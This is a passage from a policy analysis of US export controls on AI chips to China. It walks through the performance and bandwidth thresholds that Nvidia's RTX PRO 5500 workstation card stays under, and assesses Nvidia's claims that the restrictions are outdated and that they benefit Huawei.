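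TPP includes bit length because AI chips can work with long, exact numbers or short, rough ones, and they usually process twice as many when the numbers are half as long. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832, as the data-center services company Introl calculates in *BIS Reverses Course*. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

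Nvidia's advertised speeds need a correction first. They often assume that half the numbers in a model are zeros, which the chip can skip, and this doubles the figure. BIS counts the speed without skipping. For the RTX PRO 5000, a smaller card of the same generation, the data sheet from Nvidia (2026) gives 2,064 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers with the zeros skipped. The calculation is then:

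2,064 ÷ 2 = 1,032 trillion operations a second

1,032 × 4 bits = a TPP of 4,128

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls under the entry whatever its purpose. The RTX PRO 5000's TPP is about 14 percent below that threshold.

### How fast the RTX PRO 5500 can be

Nvidia's preliminary specifications for the RTX PRO 5500, as 凤凰网 listed them, include no figure for AI speed, but the number of CUDA cores, Nvidia's basic calculating units, allows an estimate. The card has 21,760 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. The RTX PRO 5000 has 14,080. If AI speed per core were the same on both cards, the RTX PRO 5500 would have a TPP of about 6,400, well over the limit.

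So Nvidia has probably slowed the card's AI arithmetic by at least a quarter. It did this before with the RTX 5090 D, the first export version of its RTX 5090 gaming card. The two gaming cards have the same 21,760 cores, but Nvidia advertised 3,352 trillion operations a second for the ordinary card and 2,375 trillion for the export version. Those speeds give the RTX 5090 a TPP of 6,704 and the RTX 5090 D a TPP of 4,750, 1 percent below the limit. The RTX PRO 5500's TPP is probably close to 4,750 as well.

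Nvidia used a cruder method on an earlier gaming card, the RTX 4090D. It cut the number of tensor cores, which do most of the AI arithmetic, from 512 to 456 and left the clock speed unchanged, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the RTX PRO 5500 performs comparably to the RTX 5090. That may be true for graphics but is unlikely for AI work if the card needs no licence. In principle, Nvidia could use an exception that lets a company export a faster chip not meant for data centers after notifying BIS. But US rules still kept the RTX 5090, which seems an obvious candidate for that exception, from official sale in China in September 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025).

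### Why it matters that this is a workstation card

A data-center chip with a TPP below 4,800 can still need a licence, because BIS also looks at performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. A second tier covers certain combinations of TPP and lower density, and exporters of those chips may be able to notify BIS instead of applying for a licence.

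BIS added a density limit in 2023 to close a loophole in the speed limit. A company that couldn't buy one large, fast chip could buy several small ones made with the same technology and link them. Each small chip would have a low TPP, but its density would be as high as the large chip's.

The RTX PRO 5500 would fail this test. Its GB202 processor measures about 750 square millimetres, so a TPP of 4,750 gives a density of about 6.3. If Nvidia sold the same board as a data-center product, it would need an export licence. But a note to entry 3A090 exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. The sale of the three million cards depends on this exemption.

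The wording concerns what the maker designs and advertises the card for, but a buyer may plan to use it for what is ordinarily called data-center work. Weimob, for example, a Chinese company that provides software for online shops, intends to link about 5,000 of the cards in its own computing cluster and rent out the spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

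Nvidia therefore has to be careful about how it presents the card. On its page for the RTX PRO 6000, a faster card with the same type of processor, Nvidia advertises the series as running "from desktop to data center". The RTX PRO 5500 is called "Workstation Edition", which fits the exemption much better. Still, a regulator could reasonably doubt that a card is meant for desktop use when most of its known customers are cloud companies. BIS could narrow the exemption without changing any of the numerical limits.

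### The bandwidth limit of April 2025

Entry 3A090 sets no limit on how fast a processor reads its memory. The US government introduced one in April 2025 through letters to individual companies, which also stopped exports of the H20. Nvidia described the new requirement only by comparison with the H20. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel had told Chinese customers that chips would need a licence if they had memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, connections to other devices of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700.

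Tom's Hardware gives the same limit of 1.4 terabytes a second in its article on the RTX 6000D, which had a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second. The RTX PRO 5500 has the same bandwidth. Its PCIe connection, the standard slot that joins a card to the rest of the computer, adds about 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The total is about 1,526 gigabytes a second, so the card also passes the combined test.

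Outsiders did not know the limit at first. In spring 2025 the Chinese brokerage GF Securities expected Nvidia's next card for China to reach 1,700 to 1,800 gigabytes a second, according to Heise's *Cat and mouse*. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) correctly predicted that the card would use GDDR7, the memory found in gaming cards, but described the restriction only as covering chips equivalent to the H20.

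The card's specifications support the figure of 1,400. The uncut RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes, seven-eighths as much, which suggests that Nvidia removed one-eighth of the memory chips along with their connections. That alone would reduce the bandwidth to 1,568. The card's bandwidth is 1,398, so Nvidia also had to run the remaining memory about 11 percent slower, and it had little reason to do that except to stay below a limit.

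The table compares Nvidia's products with these limits and with the higher pair from the January 2026 rule, for which BIS (2026) named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The TPP of the RTX PRO 5500 is the estimate above. The RTX PRO 6000 figure is based on the assumption that Nvidia counted its advertised 4,000 trillion operations per second the same way as for the RTX PRO 5000. The B300 figure is calculated from Nvidia's stated speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

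| Limit or chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No licence needed for a workstation card below* | *4,800* | *no limit* | *1,400* |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 4,128 | 48 or 72 | 1,344 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | about 4,750 | 84 | 1,398 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 8,000 | 96 | 1,792 |
| *Case-by-case review possible below* | *21,000* | *no limit* | *6,500* |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 |
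| B300 | about 60,000 | 288 | 8,000 |

Nvidia had to limit the RTX PRO 5500's speed and bandwidth, but neither set of rules limits the amount of memory. Nvidia could therefore give the card 84 gigabytes, more than two and a half times as much as the RTX 5090 has.

### What the bandwidth limit does to inference

A chip has to read the whole model to produce each word fragment, so its speed for one user depends on how fast it can read memory. With a model of 70 billion one-byte numbers, the RTX PRO 5500 produces 20 fragments a second for one user, compared with 69 for the H200 and 114 for the B300.

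Computing speed hardly matters with a single user. Each number the chip reads is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does two operations per byte. At a TPP of about 4,750, the RTX PRO 5500 could perform more than 400 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so the part of the chip that calculates is idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Operators work around this limit by processing many users' requests together. The chip reads each number once and uses it for every request in the group. In theory, the card could combine about 200 requests before calculation became the bottleneck, but it also has to store data for each conversation. The 70-gigabyte model leaves 14 gigabytes for that data on the RTX PRO 5500 and 71 on the H200. The H200 can therefore handle about five times as many conversations of the same length at once. It also reads its memory 3.4 times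 as fast. A smaller model would reduce the H200's advantage in the number of conversations, but not in memory speed.

This is why the bandwidth limit changed so much. The H20 had a TPP of about 2,400 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second. The RTX PRO 5500 has about twice the H20's TPP but about a third of its bandwidth, so for serving a large model it is in some ways worse than what Chinese companies could buy in 2024.

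### Training on many linked cards

Training differs because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on its own portion of the data. After each round, the chips combine their corrections to keep the copies identical. H200s in the same server can exchange data over NVLink at 900 gigabytes a second, while the RTX PRO 5500 has only PCIe, which is about a seventh as fast.

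How much the slow links matter depends on the size of the model. Training needs roughly 16 bytes for each of the model's numbers, since the chip also stores the corrections and a record of earlier ones. A model with four billion numbers therefore takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one card. If 1,000 cards share a round of four million word fragments, and each reaches a third of its theoretical speed, each card calculates for about one second. It needs about a quarter of a second to exchange its corrections, and much of that can happen during the calculation. The slow links therefore add little time, provided the network between the servers is fast enough.

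Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so one copy must be split across at least 14 cards. The operator can divide each layer among several cards, but the cards must exchange intermediate results at every layer, many times in a round, and they spend much of their time waiting. Other ways of dividing the model need less traffic but are harder to run efficiently, and every method performs worse on slower links.

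The early tests by ByteDance and other Chinese companies are consistent with this, since the models they pretrained were small. Three people with direct knowledge told Liu about the finding for *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*. 정 attributed the higher electricity and running costs to the cards' weaker memory and processing, because a company has to link more cards to compensate.

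Neither article quantifies the extra cost, but the specifications allow a rough estimate. Matching the computing speed of one H200 takes about 3.3 of the cards, which together cost about $38,000 and draw up to 2,000 watts, against 700 for the H200. Pretraining the model of four billion numbers on four trillion word fragments would take 1,000 cards about 11 days and use about 160 megawatt-hours of electricity, nearly three times what H200s would need. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $16,000, compared with $11.4 million for the cards.

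Electricity is therefore a minor deterrent to training small models. The price of the cards matters more, as does being unable to use them to serve customers during training. Training a large model takes far more calculation and is hampered more by slow links, so the tests' success with small models is weak evidence that the cards could replace data-center chips for the largest models.

### A limit that stays still while chips improve

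One complaint about the 2023 limit is that it has stayed the same while chips have become faster. BIS set the limit of 4,800 TPP around a product of the time, Nvidia's A100 data-center chip, which was introduced in 2020 and has a TPP of 4,992. The best chip Nvidia was selling in October 2023 had about 3.3 times the permitted TPP. The B300 has 12.5 times the permitted TPP, and Rubin will widen the gap again.

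Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar argument when he defended the H200 decision. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology," he said in a press release quoted by ArentFox Schiff. BIS followed this principle only partly, because it raised the level up to which a company can hope to get a licence but not the level at which it needs one. The new TPP ceiling of 21,000 again follows a particular product, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,800 by Introl's calculation, and it will presumably become outdated in the same way.

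A growing gap is a fault if the rule is meant to keep China a fixed distance behind, because the United States would then have to raise the limit as its own chips improve. If the rule is meant to cap what China can buy, the limit should stay where it is and the widening gap is intended. The January rule aims to preserve the American lead, which fits either purpose.

The stronger case for raising the limit is that officials wrote it for data-center chips, but it now also covers a gaming card. The RTX 5090 has about a ninth of the B300's TPP, yet Nvidia can't officially sell it in China. Nvidia has lost legal sales as a result, but Chinese buyers still get the card. In September 2025 it was widely available through unofficial dealers for less than half the price of the RTX 6000D, which sold for about 50,000 yuan, and it did better than the RTX 6000D in sample tests, according to Reuters sources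 cited by TrendForce.

However, raising the TPP limit would not be enough to allow exports of the RTX 5090, because its memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second is also too high. The bandwidth limit is harder to call out of date, because the gap between it and Nvidia's best chips had not grown by October 2026. Those chips already reached 8,000 gigabytes a second, as the B300 does, when the US government introduced the limit in April 2025. The Chinese companies mainly want the cards for inference, and for that work this newer limit is the one that restricts the RTX PRO 5500's performance.

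### A limit on one chip at a time

The opposite complaint is that BIS tests each chip separately, while AI companies use thousands together. Weimob's 5,000 cards would have the combined TPP of about 1,500 H200s. Bloomberg forecasts that 700,000 cards will reach China by the end of 2027, and their combined TPP would equal that of about 210,000 H200s. Slow links between cards make that total less useful for training, but they matter much less for inference, where each card or small group can work alone.

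When chips need a licence, applicants must give BIS the total TPP of everything they want to export, according to the text of the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026. The H200 conditions also cap shipments to China by total TPP. The RTX PRO 5500 needs no licence, so neither requirement applies to it, and a company can buy as many as Nvidia will sell it.

Officials have known about this problem for years. BIS introduced the density test in 2023 to address it, but applied the test only to data-center chips. In the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, BIS said it wanted to regulate "large clusters" of advanced chips, and it planned to limit the total computing power that many countries could import, but this rule, too, concerned chips that were already controlled.

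One existing rule applies to the whole machine. Since 2022 a company has needed a licence to export many kinds of chips, including weaker ones, if it knows they are going into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, or 100 quadrillion on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, enough space for about 400 server racks. Nvidia's data sheet lists the RTX PRO 5000 at 65 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Scaled up by the number of cores, the RTX PRO 5500 would reach about 100 trillion, so 2,000 of the cards would meet the definition if they were installed within that space.

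On paper, then, Weimob's planned cluster could be more than twice the size that counts as a supercomputer. It is less clear whether the rule would stop such a sale, because that depends on how closely the buyer packs the machines, whether BIS treats an ordinary commercial cluster as a single system, and what the seller knew. A buyer could also spread the cards over several buildings, which would hardly affect inference.

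People who think the single-chip test is outdated could ask BIS to enforce the supercomputer rule more strictly, to end the exemption for workstation cards when a customer orders thousands, or to count all Nvidia cards that go to China. Each option would have drawbacks. Engineering firms and film studios also buy workstation cards in quantity, so ending the exemption for large orders could affect them, and the accuracy of a count would depend on how well the seller knows where the cards end up.

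Both complaints are older than AI chips. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers and raised the limit several times as ordinary machines caught up with it. In December 2000 the audit office of the US Congress concluded that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many permitted computers to get the power of a forbidden one. The office also called the measure of speed outdated. Its concern was that the limit let too much computing power through, although computer makers had been complaining that it was too strict.

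### Which complaint Nvidia was making

Nvidia's wording suggests it wants looser rules. Its stock answer listed the "outdated" controls alongside Chinese import limits as obstacles, so it probably didn't mean that the controls let too much through. Nvidia would also lose the most if BIS started counting permitted cards.

Nvidia called the restrictions outdated without naming a limit or proposing a new number. The complaint is strongest against the TPP threshold. But raising that threshold modestly would do little for Nvidia's Chinese business as long as the bandwidth limit stayed at 1,400.

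## Have the restrictions handed China's market to Chinese chipmakers?

Chinese chipmakers now appear to sell more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. But they cannot make nearly enough to meet demand, and the last stage of Nvidia's decline owed as much to Beijing as to Washington. Nvidia's main commercial argument is that the restrictions protect Huawei and its smaller Chinese rivals from competition. Jensen Huang and the company have made this argument in pieces since 2025, and put together it has five steps:

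1. The restrictions pushed Nvidia out of China. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" before the export ban, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), published in June.
2. Chinese companies took Nvidia's place. Huang has called them "giants", the same article reports.
3. Their sales pay for better chips. On Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, Huang said the restrictions had spurred innovation and scale in China.
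4. Developers leave Nvidia's software. Nvidia's quarterly report of August 2026 warned that its absence was helping competitors win customers and developers, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).
5. Chinese chipmakers then compete in other countries. On the May 2025 call, Huang said that shielding them at home would strengthen them abroad.

### From 95 percent to almost nothing

Huang's 95 percent figure is Nvidia's own estimate of its market share, and he did not say which chips it covers. It is plausible for 2022, when Chinese companies had few other chips for training large models. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. ABC News reported that Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8 percent in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to 50 percent.

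Nvidia's sales in China grew under the early restrictions. The limits of 2022 and 2023 applied throughout the year that ended in January 2025, yet Nvidia's annual report gives revenue of $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong for all products, up from $10.3 billion a year earlier. The market was growing fast, and Nvidia had export-compliant chips to sell.

Nvidia's sales to China fell after the H20 became subject to a licence requirement in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that without the restrictions its revenue forecast for the following quarter would have been $8 billion higher, according to Fortune (2025). Its data-center revenue that quarter was about $41 billion, so the missing sales would have been roughly a sixth of the total. A year later, H200 shipments to China brought in less than $900 million a quarter. In November 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter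 and assumed no data-center computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

"Effectively nothing" is therefore a fair description of Nvidia's data-center sales to China, but Chinese companies also use Nvidia hardware that those sales don't include. When ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, no estimate of China's market includes them, because Nvidia sold them to a customer in Malaysia. Smugglers have also brought an unknown number of chips into China.

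The RTX PRO 5500 may not count either, because Nvidia treats workstation cards separately from data-center products. If 700,000 of the cards reach China by the end of 2027, as Bloomberg forecast, they will bring in about $8 billion. Nvidia could earn that and still report almost no data-center revenue from China.

Huawei makes a more cautious claim than Bernstein. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters at the company's conference in September 2026 that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia in the sales Huawei could count (Q&A in Huxiu, *华为轮值董事长*, 2026). He gave no figures.

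### How many chips Huawei and its rivals can make

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia worldwide. Each Ascend chip is also much slower. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's 2026 production equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

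Huawei sells mostly in China, so its output is better compared with Chinese demand. Nvidia could reportedly make at most three million RTX PRO 5500s, which are slowed-down workstation cards, in 2027. Together they would have the total processing performance (TPP) of about 900,000 H100s, matching everything Huawei makes in 2026. By December, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than nine million of the cards.

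Huawei's production is limited most by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor in a data-center chip. Chinese companies bought more than ten million foreign stacks before US restrictions on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce HBM.

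Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. The remaining 750,000 would be Ascend 950PRs, for which Huawei chose slower memory that is easier to get.

Huawei's Chinese rivals have less HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese designers share about a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026. By the same arithmetic, that is enough for roughly 70,000 Huawei-type chips, though some of these companies have stockpiles or use other memory.

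Factories are the other constraint. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on silicon. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei could compensate by using larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain defects. Huawei's newest chips use smaller pieces than before, probably because too many of the large ones failed.

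Chinese chip designers that use foreign factories also have trouble getting advanced chips made. In November 2026 TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders after new US rules closed a route that had let certain companies do without individual licences. TSMC was steering the designers to much older processes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 2 December.

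Huawei already sells every chip it makes, so the main thing it can gain from Nvidia's absence is higher prices. Ascend prices did rise. In October Huxiu cited a Reuters report that quotes for the Ascend 950DT, the model with HBM, had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months. The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The article attributes the increases mainly to the rising cost of HBM. If that is right, memory suppliers received much of the extra money. But HBM costs explain the 950DT's increase better than the 950PR's, since the 950PR probably contains no HBM.

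Huang's argument concerns the restrictions on selling AI chips to China, but Huawei's shortages come largely from separate restrictions on selling China memory and chipmaking machines. Washington could loosen the AI chip restrictions and keep the others. Nvidia would then compete for Chinese customers while Huawei's production stayed the same. This version of Nvidia's argument is the hardest to answer on commercial grounds.

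### Do the extra sales pay for better chips?

Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese suppliers would sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Cambricon's revenue rose about 4,300 percent in the first half of 2025, from a very small base.

Huawei has also kept close to its published schedule. In September 2025 it said it would launch the 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT late that year, and a new generation late in each of the following two years (Caixin Global, 2025). The 950PR arrived on time. A year after the announcement, Xu said that large systems built from the 950DT were still in testing and should ship in volume around the turn of the year.

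But Huawei cannot simply use higher revenue to buy everything it lacks, including better lithography. Without that, it has to get most of its planned gains by putting more silicon into each package, and Nvidia is doing the same with denser silicon. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's in 2026 and will be about 17.5 times as fast in 2027. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

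A secure market may matter more to the Chinese industry than any one year's revenue. A memory maker deciding whether to build a factory needs to know that it will still have customers when the factory opens, and Chinese AI companies that cannot rely on Nvidia are such customers. According to estimates used by Epoch AI, CXMT's monthly HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

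Even this growth leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Under a much more optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, its production in 2030 would reach 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output. So if protection is making Chinese chipmakers stronger, as Huang says, the effect on world supply will be small until at least the end of the decade. The effect within China will come sooner, because 12 million H100 equivalents would be a large supply for one country.

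### Software and developers

Nvidia's customers depend on its software as well as its chips. CUDA, the system for programming Nvidia's GPUs, has been in use since 2007, and most AI researchers learned on it. Code tuned for CUDA may run slowly or not at all on another company's chip. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is much less mature.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI.

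Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design company HiSilicon, argued at the September session that this barrier had shrunk greatly in 18 months. Developers used to write models in PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit, and leave the details to CUDA. Models are now so intricate that the leading laboratories write much of the low-level code themselves, in newer languages. A laboratory that has to rewrite its code anyway has less reason to stay with CUDA. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, made a similar point to new employees that month and said that Huawei's goal in computing was to become Nvidia.

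Both men work for the company that would benefit. DeepSeek's behaviour is better evidence, because it had already failed with Ascend once. DeepSeek has since released programming tools that let developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend hardware, Huxiu reports.

Epoch AI suggests that the restrictions could speed up improvements to CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips. Nvidia's software is good partly because demanding customers keep finding faults, which Nvidia then fixes. Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend find the faults in Huawei's software instead. Epoch AI thinks this process has only started, that CANN is still years behind, and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

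Software that works on both Nvidia and Chinese chips also makes it easier for a company like Alibaba to return to Nvidia after switching to Huawei. Nvidia would lose some of its power to set prices, but the loss of a customer would no longer be permanent. In September 2025, a day after news of Beijing's ban on certain Nvidia chips, Tencent announced that it had "fully adapted" its infrastructure to Chinese hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). A year later Tencent was one of the three companies that ordered three million Nvidia cards.

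When Nvidia made its "outdated" remark in October 2026, Chinese developers could still legally use CUDA on recent hardware in two ways, by buying workstation cards or by renting data-center chips abroad. The November rule on foreign data centers made renting much harder, which made Nvidia's warning about developers more convincing.

### Competition outside China

Chinese AI chips have barely reached other countries. Xu said in September that Huawei was far from meeting demand at home and had no plan for a general expansion abroad. 정 reported him as saying that Huawei was limiting foreign sales because of this shortfall. In Huxiu's version, Xu added that Huawei had supplied very small quantities to a few countries that badly needed the chips. Chinese customers come first, and foreign buyers are those who cannot get chips elsewhere or insist on a second supplier.

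Xu had a motive to say this, since Chinese customers waiting for chips would not have liked to hear about exports. But his statement agrees with outside estimates of Huawei's production. Huawei wants to sell abroad eventually and has been looking at Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Xu expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's somewhat later. If he is right, Huawei will have few chips to spare for export before 2030. Huang's prediction about competition abroad could still come true, but by late 2026 there was little sign of it.

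### What the order shows about demand

The three companies already had a Chinese alternative to the RTX PRO 5500. When the card's likely approval was reported in September, SETN's *川習會進展？中國傳放行輝達RTX晶片 字節跳動擬下訂100萬顆* predicted that it would put heavy pressure on Huawei's Ascend 950PR. The two cards cost about the same and are mainly for inference. On paper, the Huawei card computes faster, has more memory and reads it faster. The Nvidia card's TPP and the 950DT's price are estimates.

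| Card | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 | about 4,750 | 84 | 1,398 | $11,400 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 | about $12,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 | about $20,000 |

Chinese customers nevertheless ordered more than six million of the Nvidia cards by October. They may prefer Nvidia because its software gets more useful work out of the same hardware and their engineers already know it. They may also have been unable to get enough of the Huawei card, since Huawei planned to make only 750,000 in 2026. Both explanations are probably true, but the orders alone cannot show how much each contributed.

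Chinese companies passed over the similar RTX 6000D in 2025 as too expensive, which suggests that much of their interest in the RTX PRO 5500 a year later comes from scarcity.

Still, Nvidia has not lost a market where customers place $35 billion of provisional orders for a weakened product. Even if the buyers inflated their orders several times over, they wanted more Nvidia hardware than the company planned to deliver. This weakens the claim that Chinese companies have turned away from Nvidia for good. It also strengthens Nvidia's simpler complaint that it has to forgo sales to willing customers, since companies that want this card would surely have wanted an H200 or a B300 more. BNN Bloomberg contrasted the demand for the card with Huang's claim that Nvidia's share had fallen to nothing.

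Lost sales in China have cost Nvidia little so far. Its revenue in the quarter reported in November was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, and its commitments to suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. While factory capacity is short, Nvidia can find another buyer for almost any data-center chip it cannot sell to China. The Chinese market would matter much more if demand elsewhere slowed.

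### The buyers move money to Chinese chips

In December the same three companies were planning to spend less on Nvidia, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Tencent was considering spending up to half of its 2027 budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware on Chinese suppliers instead, and Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. Reuters's sources attributed the changes to the November restrictions on foreign data centers.

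The most direct evidence for Nvidia's argument is that large customers began to redirect money from Nvidia to its competitors within weeks of a new US rule. Huawei would remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, and Tencent might also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in. Alibaba would spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance would spend more on chips it designs itself and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

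However, the companies had not decided how much to move, and were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Some of the money they had set aside for Nvidia may not go to any chipmaker. Reuters' sources said Chinese factories could not keep up with demand, and three of them expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target for data-center capacity.

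The report also says Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (a little over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. That minimum would pay for fewer than 400,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards, while an equal third of the three companies' October orders would be a million. Tencent's share of the orders may have been small, its real budget may have been much larger than the minimum, or it may have ordered far more cards than it expected to receive.

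Orders for the card had continued to rise even as budgets shifted. The companies seem to be buying whatever chips they can get from both countries and redirecting the money they can no longer spend on renting Nvidia chips.

### Would Beijing have backed its own chipmakers anyway?

Many critics of Nvidia's argument say that Beijing would have built up its own chip industry whatever Washington allowed. China's leaders have wanted to reduce their dependence on foreign chips since long before the AI restrictions. By September 2025 the government had reportedly told data-center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *'I'm disappointed with what I see' says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Under that rule, Nvidia could not have kept more than half of those operators' business, even without US restrictions.

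The timing of Nvidia's decline partly supports the critics. Bernstein forecasts that Nvidia's market share will fall from 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2026. For most of that period, Washington was willing to license the H20 or the H200, but Beijing discouraged or blocked the purchases. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, likewise linked Chinese chipmakers' expected gains to Beijing's push for self-reliance.

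Nvidia replies that it did well in China until the United States intervened. Huang told the Associated Press that after 30 years in the country the company had been "competing just fine". Beijing already had an industrial policy for chips in those years, but Chinese companies still bought almost all of their AI chips from Nvidia.

This is a reasonable reply about the past, but it proves less than Huang suggests. In 2022 Beijing could hardly have told its technology companies to use Chinese chips, because there were few good ones. Huawei was already developing chips before the AI restrictions, and Washington gave it a strong reason to do so in 2019 by cutting it off from American technology. That decision had nothing to do with what Nvidia could sell, so Nvidia would face some of this competition even if Washington had never restricted its chips.

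The restrictions probably made Beijing's policy much easier to carry out. A Chinese company that can buy the best chip from a reliable supplier will resist an order to buy a worse one, but it will resist less if the supplier has had to withdraw its products several times in four years. Xu made this argument in September, when he said that China could not live with a seller who offers a chip one day and refuses to sell it the next. He thought a steady supply was worth having even if the chips were less advanced.

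His argument would still apply if Washington lifted the restrictions, because a later administration could bring them back. Huang has accepted that Beijing also decides whether Nvidia can sell in China. After Beijing banned the RTX 6000D in September 2025, he said Nvidia could serve a country's market only with that country's consent, PC Gamer reported.

Beijing was ready to accept the RTX PRO 5500 once Chinese chips ran short, which suggests that it wants Nvidia to supply what Chinese factories cannot. If that remains the policy, Nvidia's sales in China will depend on the size of the shortage and will shrink as Huawei and CXMT expand. Looser US rules would let Nvidia sell better and more profitable chips to meet the shortage, but would not prolong it. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach about $67 billion in 2030 and Chinese companies to supply 86 percent of it, which would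 leave about $9 billion that year for Nvidia and all other foreign suppliers combined.

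## Do the restrictions still slow Chinese AI?

The restrictions probably still slow Chinese AI, but only by months, and nobody has shown how many. Chinese companies own a small share of the world's AI computing power, and some of their own engineers have complained of a shortage. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones, partly thanks to chips rented abroad or smuggled into China. The effect on Chinese AI matters more for judging Nvidia's remark than Nvidia's market share does, because the US government justifies the restrictions mainly on national security grounds.

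### The argument for holding back the best chips

A laboratory with few chips has to choose between training a larger model on more data, running more experiments to find out which training methods work, and keeping enough capacity to serve paying customers. After training, a country with more computing power can also run more copies of the same model at once.

Supporters of the restrictions add that advanced AI has military uses and that China can't make enough good chips itself. At a House committee hearing in April 2026, the chairman, John Moolenaar, said AI was already changing how the United States fights wars and that the country had to "maintain a decisive lead", according to the American Enterprise Institute's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has warned that if China overtook the United States, authoritarian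 governments would shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the restrictions, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and needs Nvidia's chips.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that restricting chips was the best way to maximize the US advantage in the short term. It was writing about the B30A, a scaled-down version of the B300 that Nvidia hoped to sell to China. The institute also rejected Nvidia's argument that the restrictions help Huawei.

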